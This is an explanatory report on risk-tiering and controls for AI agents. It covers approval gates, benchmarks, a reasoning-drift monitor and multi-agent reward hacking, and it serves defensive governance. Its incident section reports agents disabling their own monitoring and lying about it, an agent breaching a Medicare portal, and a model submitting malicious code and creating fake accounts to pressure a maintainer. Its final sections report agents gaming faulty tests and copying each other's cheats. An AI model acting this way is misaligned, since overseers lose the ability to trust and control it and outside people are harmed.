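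Isolation also has to separate agents from each other. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a customer support agent checks a scheduling component's permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, then move on to the billing and refund agents because nothing separates the agents from each other.

A log can help prevent harm only if someone or something reads it in time. IMDA suggests alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many calls to one tool. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones halt the agent until a person has reviewed them. The log must also survive the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends denying agents write access to logs and requiring human approval for any request to delete them. Either measure would have saved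 the firewall logs in the agency's example of the patching agent.

Testing before release can show whether such barriers work. IMDA describes a test of an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers logged in through seven user accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about four areas of the business, such as a hotel's revenue, to check whether the agent would reveal data the user was not allowed to see. Such testing makes leaks less likely but does not limit any that still occur.

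### Limits on totals

The retailer's $500 limit applies to each refund separately, so the agent could pay the same customer four refunds of $480, a total of $1,920. The retailer therefore also needs a cumulative limit. If the agent may pay any one customer at most $1,000 in 30 days, it can pay the first two refunds, which total $960, but must refer the third to staff.

A limit per customer works only if the retailer can recognise the same customer, and a fraud ring may use many accounts. A further limit on the agent's total payouts covers that case. IMDA reports that Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses such a limit for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. The ceiling suits payroll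 because the total is predictable, but it would not catch a payment of the right amount to the wrong employee.

Refunds are less predictable, so a limit on the total has to leave room for busy days. How much protection it gives then depends on other controls. If the agent can pay out at most *r* dollars an hour, staff need *t* hours to notice a problem and stop it, and each payment waits *d* hours before it leaves the retailer's account, then

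maximum loss = r × (t − d)

as long as *t* is greater than *d*. If staff stop the agent sooner than that, they can cancel every bad payment and the loss is zero.

Suppose the agent pays 1,800 refunds a day without review, at an average of $60 each. That averages $4,500 an hour, so the retailer sets the limit at $9,000 an hour. If staff need three hours to stop a fraud and payments go out immediately, the retailer can lose $27,000. Holding each payment for two hours cuts the maximum loss to $9,000. Customers would hardly notice the delay, because refunds often take days to arrive.

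Earlier, a fraudster who tricked the agent into 100 refunds could take $50,000, which is impact 3 on the scale in GovTech's guide for governance teams. A loss of $9,000 is impact 2. If the retailer requires both impact and likelihood to be at least 3, the fraud no longer counts as a relevant risk. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after controls, depends here on the assumption that staff need only three hours. If nobody notices for a whole day, the loss under the same settings is $198,000. The retailer should measure how long its staff take, perhaps with an unannounced drill, and add a daily limit in case they are slower than expected.

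### The workload of approval

Approval gates are harder to scale than spending limits because each approval takes a person's time. Suppose the retailer pays 2,000 refunds a day. At a minute each, approving them all would take 33 hours, more than four people could do in an eight-hour day. If the $500 limit sends only the largest tenth to staff, the work takes 3.3 hours.

A minute may not be enough for each review. In the earlier calculation, a review cost $4, which pays for eight minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. At eight minutes each, reviewing even the largest tenth would take 27 hours.

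Rules that require approval for whole types of action can mean several approvals for a single task. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guidance on agents, recommends human approval for spending, external communications and updates to systems of record. A refund that triggers a payment, an email to the customer and a change to the order would need approval on all three grounds. If the software sent a separate request for each, 2,000 refunds a day would produce 6,000 requests. The same rules are reasonable for an agent that buys laboratory equipment twice a week, but they would defeat the purpose of using an agent for refunds.

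*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem with two systems, one that sends its reviewer five approval requests a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and primed to click "approve", so a malicious action late in the day gets through. The example is hypothetical, but it suggests a useful way to set an approval threshold. The retailer can first decide how many refunds its staff can read properly in a day and then choose which ones to send them. Size is only a rough guide, since a $450 refund with no matching double charge in the records probably deserves more attention than a $600 refund with an obvious one.

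### Whether approval catches errors

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) is the most direct study of what happens as reviewers handle more requests. It examined how people review code changes that AI agents propose, and found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a reviewer's experience.

The study tested other explanations. The changes did not get smaller over time, so the later ones were apparently not simpler. Reviewers' approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general. The study fitted a statistical model for each of 343 reviewers to separate the effect of experience from that of the calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them, but with the date for only 46%. If better agents explained the trend, the date should have mattered more.

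These checks make habituation plausible but don't prove it. Reviewers gain experience as time passes, so a model can only roughly separate the effect of experience from that of the date. A short code change can also be harder to judge than a long one. More importantly, the approval rate doesn't measure missed errors, and it would also rise if reviewers had learned to recognise sound changes quickly.

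*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often approval works. Hiring more reviewers would help with the number of prompts, but not with prompts that leave out information.

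A better approval screen can help with the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several versions in a user study. Showing reviewers the evidence accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. A version that also assembled the evidence into a statement of consequences was associated with a further drop and faster decisions, though with wide uncertainty. For the refund agent, the screen should show that a $480 refund is the customer's fourth this month and brings the total to $1,920, because a reviewer who sees only "$480" has no reason to refuse.

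According to the study, a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so each statement in it should link to evidence they can inspect. Participants who saw the summary also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those who saw a log. This problem could be much larger in practice, because half the requests in the study were malicious. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. If half of 2,000 requests are bad, the reviewer stops 800 bad ones and blocks 50 good ones. If only 1% are bad, the same reviewer stops 16 and blocks 99, so about six honest customers have to wait for every bad refund caught. Reviewers who rarely see a bad request may also look less carefully, which would lower the 80% catch rate.

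IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, because few overrides or very short review times may signal rubber-stamping. But a low override rate can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides only 1%, which looks much the same as carelessness. The retailer can tell the difference by planting refunds it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the scans.

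The evidence supports approval gates for a small number of consequential actions, where the approver has good information on the screen. It gives little reason to rely on one person to approve hundreds of routine actions a day. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often, so fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less oversight.

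### How published schemes assign controls

Published schemes differ in what they rank. GovTech ranks controls, TrustX and Stanford rank systems, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners rank actions.

| Scheme | What it ranks | Lightest level | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovTech | Controls | Consider the control | Adopt the control as written |
| TrustX | Agents | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs | Third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |
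| Stanford | AI systems | Self-deployment checklist, user awareness, reassessment by the owner | Human oversight, annual review, a tested kill switch |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Actions | Approval by several agents, for moderate stakes | Approval by several agents and a human |

Level and tier numbers mean different things in different schemes, which can mislead anyone who reads more than one. GovTech's Level 0 contains the controls that nobody may waive, and its Level 2 contains those that are good to consider. Tier 3 is the riskiest in the TrustX scheme, and level 4 is the safest on the NCSC's network scale. A policy that mentions "level 2 controls" should therefore name the scheme.

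GovTech's levels show how mandatory a control is once a risk is relevant, rather than sorting agents into tiers. For prompt injection through malicious websites, for example, Level 0 requires an agent to search through a structured interface instead of reading raw web pages, and to have filters that check for attacks. Level 1 adds a preference for results from trusted sites. An agent that never uses the web needs none of these controls, whatever its overall tier. GovTech also lists some risks with no known effective control, so that a team has to decide whether to accept them instead of overlooking them.

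*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* works the other way round, from the agent's tier to a set of controls. The middle tier, for instance, gets limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. An agent in the highest tier may also need board approval. If the refund agent is in that tier, outside validators may examine it and regulators may receive reports on it, but neither measure would stop four refunds of $480. The framework's examples of controls don't include a spending limit, though "model behaviour boundaries" could cover one. A separate checklist partly makes up for this by letting factors such as financial transactions influence which controls the framework recommends.

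Stanford's requirements are cumulative, so a system in the highest tier must also meet those of the lower tiers, such as accuracy testing and a way to pass problems to a human. Stanford also sorts agents into three categories, each with its own controls: those that help one person, those that run internal workflows, and those that deal with outsiders. It asks for a single category per system, but an agent like the retailer's would fit two and need both sets of controls. It would need content filters and a named person on call because it talks to customers, and narrow credentials, a sandbox and full audit logs because it changes internal records.

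Several of these requirements are too vague to check. "Human oversight" could mean that someone approves every action or that someone reads a report each quarter. GovTech has a better standard, which is that a control should state who does what, to what, and by when. GovTech's own examples don't fully meet this standard. For instance, "prioritise search results from verified, high-quality domains" doesn't specify who verifies the domains.

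The schemes also differ on when an agent needs a kill switch. The TrustX examples first include one at the middle tier, Stanford requires a tested one only at the highest tier, and the NCSC guidance, according to Heaton, calls for one for agents generally. The NCSC's position is the most sensible because a kill switch costs little and an operator may need to stop even a low-tier agent if an attacker takes it over or its tier turns out to be wrong.

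The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance recommends agents only for low-risk tasks but also prescribes approvals for high-stakes actions. These positions can be consistent if the approvals are meant to stop a low-risk agent from moving into more dangerous work. On a strict reading, the recommendation may exclude an agent that pays thousands of refunds a day. Having several agents approve an action takes few resources but may add less safety than it appears. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent. Checkers that run on the same model may miss the same errors, so together they could still miss close to 10%.

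IMDA assigns no tiers, so organisations design their own schemes. Its framework lists factors that raise impact or likelihood, and suggests approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. The framework's case studies show how some organisations have designed their schemes.

### Tiers within one agent

Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses one agent for all its internal IT requests but applies different controls to different types of request. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

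- The lowest tier has 60% of requests, such as password resets. The agent resolves them with the person who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- The middle tier has 30%, such as corrections to the links between systems. The agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- The highest tier has 10%, such as security changes. The agent does not touch them.

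Separate tiers for different actions work better than one tier for the whole agent, which would either make engineers handle password resets or let the agent change security settings. The retailer could likewise let its agent automatically pay small refunds that match a double charge, require approval for larger or unmatched ones, and block access to customers' bank details.

One weakness of Dayos's lowest tier, though, is that it includes requests for access to systems, on the grounds that every action in the tier is reversible. An administrator can withdraw access at any time, but the person will still know what they have read. An audit every two weeks could also find wrongly granted access long after the damage is done. The requester is the one who confirms the agent's solution, so the confirmation offers no protection against a dishonest request. The case study reports savings of $121,000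 a year in licence fees, but no error rates.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, also sets its controls by type of action. It reads files without approval but asks before it edits them. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, even though a command can do more harm than an edit. CodeBuddy compensates by monitoring commands and asking again if one looks suspicious, even if the user has approved similar ones. It also explains complex commands in plain language, which addresses the uninformative prompts in the study of file problems.

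### The cost for harmless agents

Tiers can require expensive controls for agents that could do little harm. The agent from earlier that emails the lunch menu to one office can fall in the highest TrustX tier because nobody can recall an email. If outside validation costs $20,000 and the agent saves an hour of work a week, worth $30, the validation would take almost 13 years to pay for itself. The office would either give up the agent or run it without telling anyone, and an unregistered agent has only the controls its owner thinks of. Stanford apparently expects some unregistered use, since its controls for personal assistants include a search for tools that staff use without approval.

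Controls can make agents harder to adopt, even for organisations that take safety seriously. IMDA describes how GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025, first to its own employees, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech's framework for adding those connections originally required developers to set up complex local environments, but it dropped that requirement to make adoption easier. It also let users run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval, so isolation replaced some of the human review.

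TrustX replies that early scrutiny helps products last. That answer suits the paper's example of software that transcribes doctors' conversations with patients, where a mistake can injure someone, but it is weak for low-risk uses such as the lunch menu.

A tiered scheme can keep the controls on its lowest tier very light. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels get a quick review, while those at the highest levels stay switched off until software can enforce the company's rules as the agent runs. Without tiers, MSD would have to give every agent the full review or review none of them.

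Many controls also take little extra work per agent once an organisation has built them. One logging system, one register of agents and one shutdown mechanism can serve hundreds of agents. Other controls, such as outside validation and approval of individual actions, take up people's time for each agent, so a scheme should reserve them for agents that could do serious harm.

The owner of a harmless agent should also be able to reach a lower tier by giving up a permission. If the lunch agent can send only a fixed template to one internal mailing list, the worst it can do is send the wrong menu. A scheme should not still require outside validation just because a sent email can't be undone, when it can do so little harm.

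## Testing a threshold and keeping it current

A tier decides how much scrutiny an agent gets, so a wrong tier either wastes reviewers' time or leaves a dangerous agent with too few controls. Three tests can show whether a scheme assigns tiers well:

1. Independent assessors put the same agent in the same tier.
2. Under the same controls, agents in higher tiers cause more incidents, or worse ones, than agents in lower tiers.
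3. The controls attached to a tier reduce that harm.

A scheme can pass one test and fail the others. For example, if a rule put every agent whose name begins with a vowel in the highest tier, assessors would always agree on an agent's tier, but the tier would predict nothing.

The published schemes offer little evidence on any of the three. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* provides only illustrative ratings, and *Recursive Governance* provides only a simulation. Khoo and colleagues leave validating GovTech's risks and controls to future work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that IMDA's framework sorts risks by type of consequence, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches, so it has no tiers to test.

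Two newer papers focus more on whether different raters classify agents alike. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, proposes a standard statement of how autonomously an agent acts, in what setting, with which permitted actions and under which controls. It includes a plan to check whether different institutions classify the same agents alike. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently AI judges place agents on an eight-level scale. The scale rates how well developers have engineered an agent and isn't a risk threshold, but a risk threshold could suffer from the same disagreements.

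| Scheme | Assessors agree | Higher tiers have worse incidents | Controls reduce harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustX | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| GovTech (Khoo and colleagues) | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| *Recursive Governance* | No evidence | No evidence | Simulation only |
| Agent Reliability Profiles (Hsu and colleagues) | Test planned | Open question | No evidence |
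| AgentStripes (Naik and colleagues) | AI judges, 30 agents | No evidence | No evidence |

### Agreement between assessors

Agreement is the easiest of the three to test, and studies of related tasks suggest how much to expect. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time.

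In a scheme that uses the highest rating, a one-level difference between assessors on a single dimension can change an agent's tier. TrustX's typical transaction agent gets a 2 on three dimensions and a 1 on the other nine, which puts it in the middle tier. If a second assessor had an independent 10% chance of raising each 2 to a 3, they would put the agent in the highest tier 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

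Specific questions seem to help raters agree on how severe a threat is. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight raters assessed threats to AP2, a protocol that lets agents make payments. They answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula turned the answers into a severity band. Pairs of raters arrived at the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.80. With only 25 threats, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

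Those raters all worked from the same description of the system. Assessors in a company usually have to find out for themselves what an agent can do, and Naik and colleagues show that this can change the rating. Their AI judges rated 30 public agents from code and documentation. A new panel given the same files assigned the same level to 27 of the 30 agents, but a new panel given a different selection of files did so for only 11 of 22, which is no better than chance. The judges mostly agreed on what they could see, but a missing file could change the level by leaving a required safeguard unrated. A company testing its own scheme should therefore let each assessor gather evidence separately.

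The same study suggests that calibrating the safety thresholds matters more than calibrating the weights. In 2,000 trials, random changes to the weights and related settings altered the final level of at most one of the 30 agents, while loosening a single safety threshold by one point altered the levels of 13.

Real agents are harder to sort into autonomy levels than survey answers are, because an agent's settings can be misleading. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), raters agreed closely (alpha of 0.93) when they sorted developers' survey answers about AI autonomy into five levels. For a real agent, Hsu and colleagues would check the approval logs for rubber-stamping and, if they found it, rate the agent as more autonomous. An assessor who reads the configuration could therefore put the agent in a different tier from one who reads the logs, and the one who reads the logs would be right.

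Assessors can also agree and be wrong. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three AI judges agreed closely when grading the severity of agents' actions (alpha of 0.91). Yet all three missed every case in which a later step made an earlier action worse, scoring these cases 4 when the correct score was 6.

Some disagreement comes from values, and a clearer rubric won't remove it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) asked mental health experts to rate chatbot replies. Only about 19% of the variation in their ratings of potential harm reflected real differences between replies. The experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes cases, because they held different views of what a chatbot should do. If two managers disagree about whether a wrongly refused refund is a serious harm, more training won't help, and someone senior has to decide.

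### Incidents and controls

None of the schemes in the table has been checked against real incidents. Such a check is difficult because the highest tier also has the strictest controls. If those controls work well, that tier may have the fewest incidents, and simply comparing incidents across tiers would make the tiers look useless.

Serious incidents are also rare. Suppose that 2% of middle-tier agents and 6% of highest-tier agents have one each year. A study would need about 370 agents in each tier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many, so an insurer, a regulator or an industry body would have to pool records from several companies.

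A single company can learn more by counting near misses, such as payments that a spending limit blocked, than by counting incidents. Near misses are more common, and they appear in the record even when a control has prevented the harm. The company should divide the count by the number of tasks, since an agent that runs all day will have more near misses than one that runs once a week.

The third test is easier when a threshold applies to single actions. The retailer's staff review refunds above $500, so it can compare losses on refunds of $450 to $500 with those on refunds of $500 to $550. The two groups should be much alike except for the review. If the reviewed refunds lose less money, the review is probably working. Fraudsters who know the limit will stay just under it, which would make the review look better than it is. An unusual number of refunds at $490 would reveal them.

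Other controls can run silently at first. A new fraud filter could record which refunds it would have blocked, without blocking any, while staff check a sample to see which were bad. This shows how many bad refunds the filter would catch and how many honest customers it would delay.

### Why test results may not carry over

Because incidents are scarce, organisations often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked them alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones. The table shows results for four of the models, where a higher figure means a less safe model.

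| Model | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | AgentDojo (prompt injection) | InjecAgent (prompt injection) | ODCV-Bench (breaking rules to meet a target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Some of this disagreement is expected, because a model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still obey instructions hidden in a web page. A deployer should therefore choose a benchmark that tests the harm it fears.

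The two benchmarks for prompt injection are more troubling because they are supposed to measure the same harm. Ten of the twelve models scored 0% on InjecAgent but between 50% and 100% on AgentDojo. If a company required that fewer than 5% of injection attacks succeed, all ten would pass on InjecAgent and fail on AgentDojo. Each 0% score also comes from just 50 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 7%, which is above the company's limit.

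Most benchmarks also differ from real use. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued, 34 run in simulated settings. Twenty-four measure safety but not usefulness, so an agent that refused every task could get a perfect score on them. None of the 40 is designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently.

Consistency matters because a deployed agent repeats similar tasks thousands of times. *τ-bench* (Yao and colleagues, 2024) gave customer service agents the same tasks repeatedly. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Models have improved greatly since, but an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding in eight independent attempts in a row.

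Small changes in the setup can also have large effects. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of scheming (a model covertly working against the people overseeing it) in which removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. A deployer who tests an agent without one of its real tools could get a very misleading result. So could a deployer who tests an agent alone when it will work among others, since agents can pick up cheating from each other.

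In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute investigated by replaying the scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The newer models could be less prone to attack, or they could just be better at recognising a test.

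The replay is also evidence against relying on an easier test, asking a model what it would do. When the institute asked Mythos 5 separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Telling it during the task that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

Hsu and colleagues list models' ability to recognise tests among their open questions. Their proposed shared benchmark would use hidden scenarios that change regularly, so a model couldn't memorise the test, but it could still notice that it was being tested. A deployer can do better by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from real work. If the agent breaks a rule in one test run in 1,000 but in one real run in 100, the tests don't reflect how it behaves in real work.

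### How a tier goes stale

Even a correct tier describes an agent only as it was on the day of the assessment. The retailer's refund agent scored 21.2 under the weighted formula in *Recursive Governance*, where the highest tier starts at 28.5. Letting the agent issue gift cards and pay into new bank accounts, neither of which anyone can reverse, would raise its score to 24.8. If the retailer instead stopped sending unusual cases to staff, the score would rise to 25.4. Either change alone would leave the agent in the middle tier, but together they would raise its score to 29.0, which is in the highest tier. Two managers could each approve one change, see correctly that it doesn't affect the tier by itself, and miss the combined result. The retailer should therefore rescore the agent as it currently stands after every change.

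The schemes broadly agree on what should prompt a new assessment. TrustX lists new integrations, changes in how the agent is deployed, and wider access to data. Hsu and colleagues add the removal of an important control, new routes for delegating work between agents, and any change of model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour. Their example profiles also expire after a month, which catches changes that nobody reported. They also leave open how much to retest after each kind of change.

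*Recursive Governance* automates some of this. Software stores a fingerprint of the agent's approved prompt and compares it with the prompt in use. It checks agents in the highest tier on every run, those in the middle tier daily, and those in the lowest tier weekly. A mismatch suspends the agent. The daily check seems too slow. At its usual rate, the refund agent could pay out $108,000 without review under an altered prompt before the next check. Comparing two fingerprints takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to check less often than every run.

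When the provider changes the underlying model, the scheme also suspends the agent until it passes validation again. It allows no exceptions in the top two tiers. This is safe, but it would suddenly leave the retailer's staff with 2,000 refunds a day to handle. If the provider allows it, the retailer can stay on a fixed version of the model and test the new one alongside it before switching.

### A monitor for drift

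An agent can also change while its settings stay the same, for example because its customers start asking for different things. Narayanan and Nagaraj designed a monitor for this in *Recursive Governance*. The monitor looks for changes in an agent's written reasoning, on the theory that an agent might keep approving the same share of loans while its reasons for approving them shift.

To build the monitor's baseline, the institution collects the agent's reasoning during validation from at least 500 runs for the highest tier, 200 for the middle and 50 for the lowest. The runs must cover the agent's normal tasks and difficult cases, and people must check at least 10% of the runs. A language model converts each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The average of these vectors is the baseline, *g*.

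In use, the monitor averages the vectors from the latest 100 runs to get *p*, and calculates the distance

D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages. *D* is 0 if they point the same way and grows as they diverge. In the simulation, the threshold for highest-tier agents was about 0.02, or an angle of about 12 degrees.

The response has two stages. If *D* exceeds the threshold by no more than 50%, the agent keeps running while a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. If *D* is higher than that, or if the review is still open after a set time (two days in the highest tier), the monitor takes the agent offline, along with the agents that depend on it. The agent can return only after full validation. This division is sensible because reading some transcripts is less disruptive than stopping an agent.

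The placement of the threshold matters because even a perfectly stable agent will show some distance, since two samples of its runs are never identical. A simple way to estimate this noise is to split the 500 baseline runs in half and measure the distance between the two averages. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set the threshold this way, it falsely flagged normal highest-tier agents about 90% of the time, although the target was 5%.

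The cause was sample size. The expected distance between two averages of normal runs is roughly proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in each. Calibration compared two halves of 250 runs each, which gives a sum of 0.008. In use, the monitor compares 500 baseline runs with 100 recent ones, which gives 0.012, so normal distances are about 50% larger than in calibration.

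A 50% error leads to a 90% false alarm rate because each vector in the simulation has 128 numbers. Random differences across so many numbers largely even out, so the distances between normal samples are all similar. By a rough calculation, the threshold that only 5% of the half-and-half comparisons exceed is about 20% above the average distance in those comparisons. Normal distances in use average 50% above that same average, so nearly all of them cross the threshold. The remedy is to calibrate with the sample sizes the monitor will use, by repeatedly drawing 500 runs and 100 runs at random from the baseline.

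With that correction, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and caught all seven that had drifted. But this was a simulation with artificial vectors and no AI model. The drift was also large, at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether the monitor would catch a subtle change. Ten normal agents are too few to confirm the false alarm rate, because at the rates the scheme allows, there was a better than even chance of seeing no false alarms among them.

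Those rates need review before anyone adopts them. The scheme allows false alarms in 5% of checks for the highest tier but 10% for the lowest. Each time a bank checked 20 highest-tier agents and 200 lowest-tier ones, it would get about one false alarm from the first group and 20 from the second, so its reviewers would spend most of their time on the least important agents.

The monitor also has two limits that better calibration can't fix. The paper acknowledges that written reasoning doesn't always reflect what led a model to act. And an average over 100 runs barely moves if one run goes badly wrong, so the monitor is suited to gradual change and can miss a single run that does serious harm.

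### Three incidents from 2026

Reviewers can use incidents as a rough check on the schemes by asking which tier each agent would have had and whether that tier's controls were relevant to what went wrong.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). On October 20, the company described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

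An agent that can weaken a company's safety monitoring would probably be in the highest TrustX tier, because the damage could spread across the company. One of the controls for that tier is continuous monitoring, which is what these agents weakened. That control would have failed unless something else stopped the agents from changing it. The Australian Signals Directorate's advice to deny agents write access to their logs addresses this problem and applies equally well to monitoring settings.

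In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Here the schemes could disagree sharply. TrustX puts any fully autonomous agent in the highest tier. The weighted score in *Recursive Governance* counts only the tools that an agent's owner has declared. For example, a fully autonomous research agent with an impact rating of 3, one web tool and one tool that makes reversible changes would score 10.4, well inside the lowest tier, where the only required test is a check on the agent's outputs. The score would not account for a Medicare portal, because the agent was never supposed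 to go there and its owner would not have listed it as a tool.

Restricting the agent to approved destinations would have been the most relevant control, and it works at any tier. TrustX's highest tier also includes reports to regulators, which would not have prevented the breach but might have shortened the three-month delay.

The third incident occurred in the AI Security Institute's July test. The institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

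TrustX would again give the highest tier, because the agent could reach other organisations' systems. Under the weighted score, the tier would depend on how someone rated the impact of a test that nobody expected to touch a real project. That scheme's prompt injection tests cover attacks on the agent, but in this case the agent carried out the attack, so a list of approved destinations would have helped more. Hsu and colleagues also propose testing whether an agent notices when a request or system is outside its approved scope and stops. A safety test run with safeguards off is itself a deployment, so it needs its own tier and controls.

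TrustX put all three in the highest tier, which is weak evidence in its favour. Four of its seven typical agents are in that tier too, so a rule with no predictive value would put all three there about 19% of the time. It is also easy to give an agent a high rating once its failure is public. OpenAI's 19 cases are also inconclusive without the number of runs they came from and the tier each agent would have had beforehand. If developers and deployers recorded an agent's tier before it started work, and published it with any incident report, future cases would be a much better test.

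## How failures arise and spread among interacting agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of visible tests, one of which was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

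When agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the cheating began without an example to copy, as 33% of team members cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of the 68 team members that did not read it. A deployer could easily write such a sentence without noticing that it rewards cheating.

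The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record and changed one thing at a time. Each row of the table compares agents within one experiment, and all the agents were built on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change to what the agent saw | Cheated without the change | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
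| One honest warning about an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 15% |
| Two honest warnings about an unlabelled cheat | 76% | 2.5% |

In another experiment, warnings worked far less well when the record labeled the cheat "accepted". With that label, 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading either. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Agents seem to treat a label as permission, but they can still learn the method from rejected code. Deleting that code from the record might help, though Vaid leaves this to future research.

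The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied widely between models. It raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The effect also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not, so the restart removed most of the effect. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the exact rates may not hold for other work.

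### From one cheat to a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no code had an "accepted" label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

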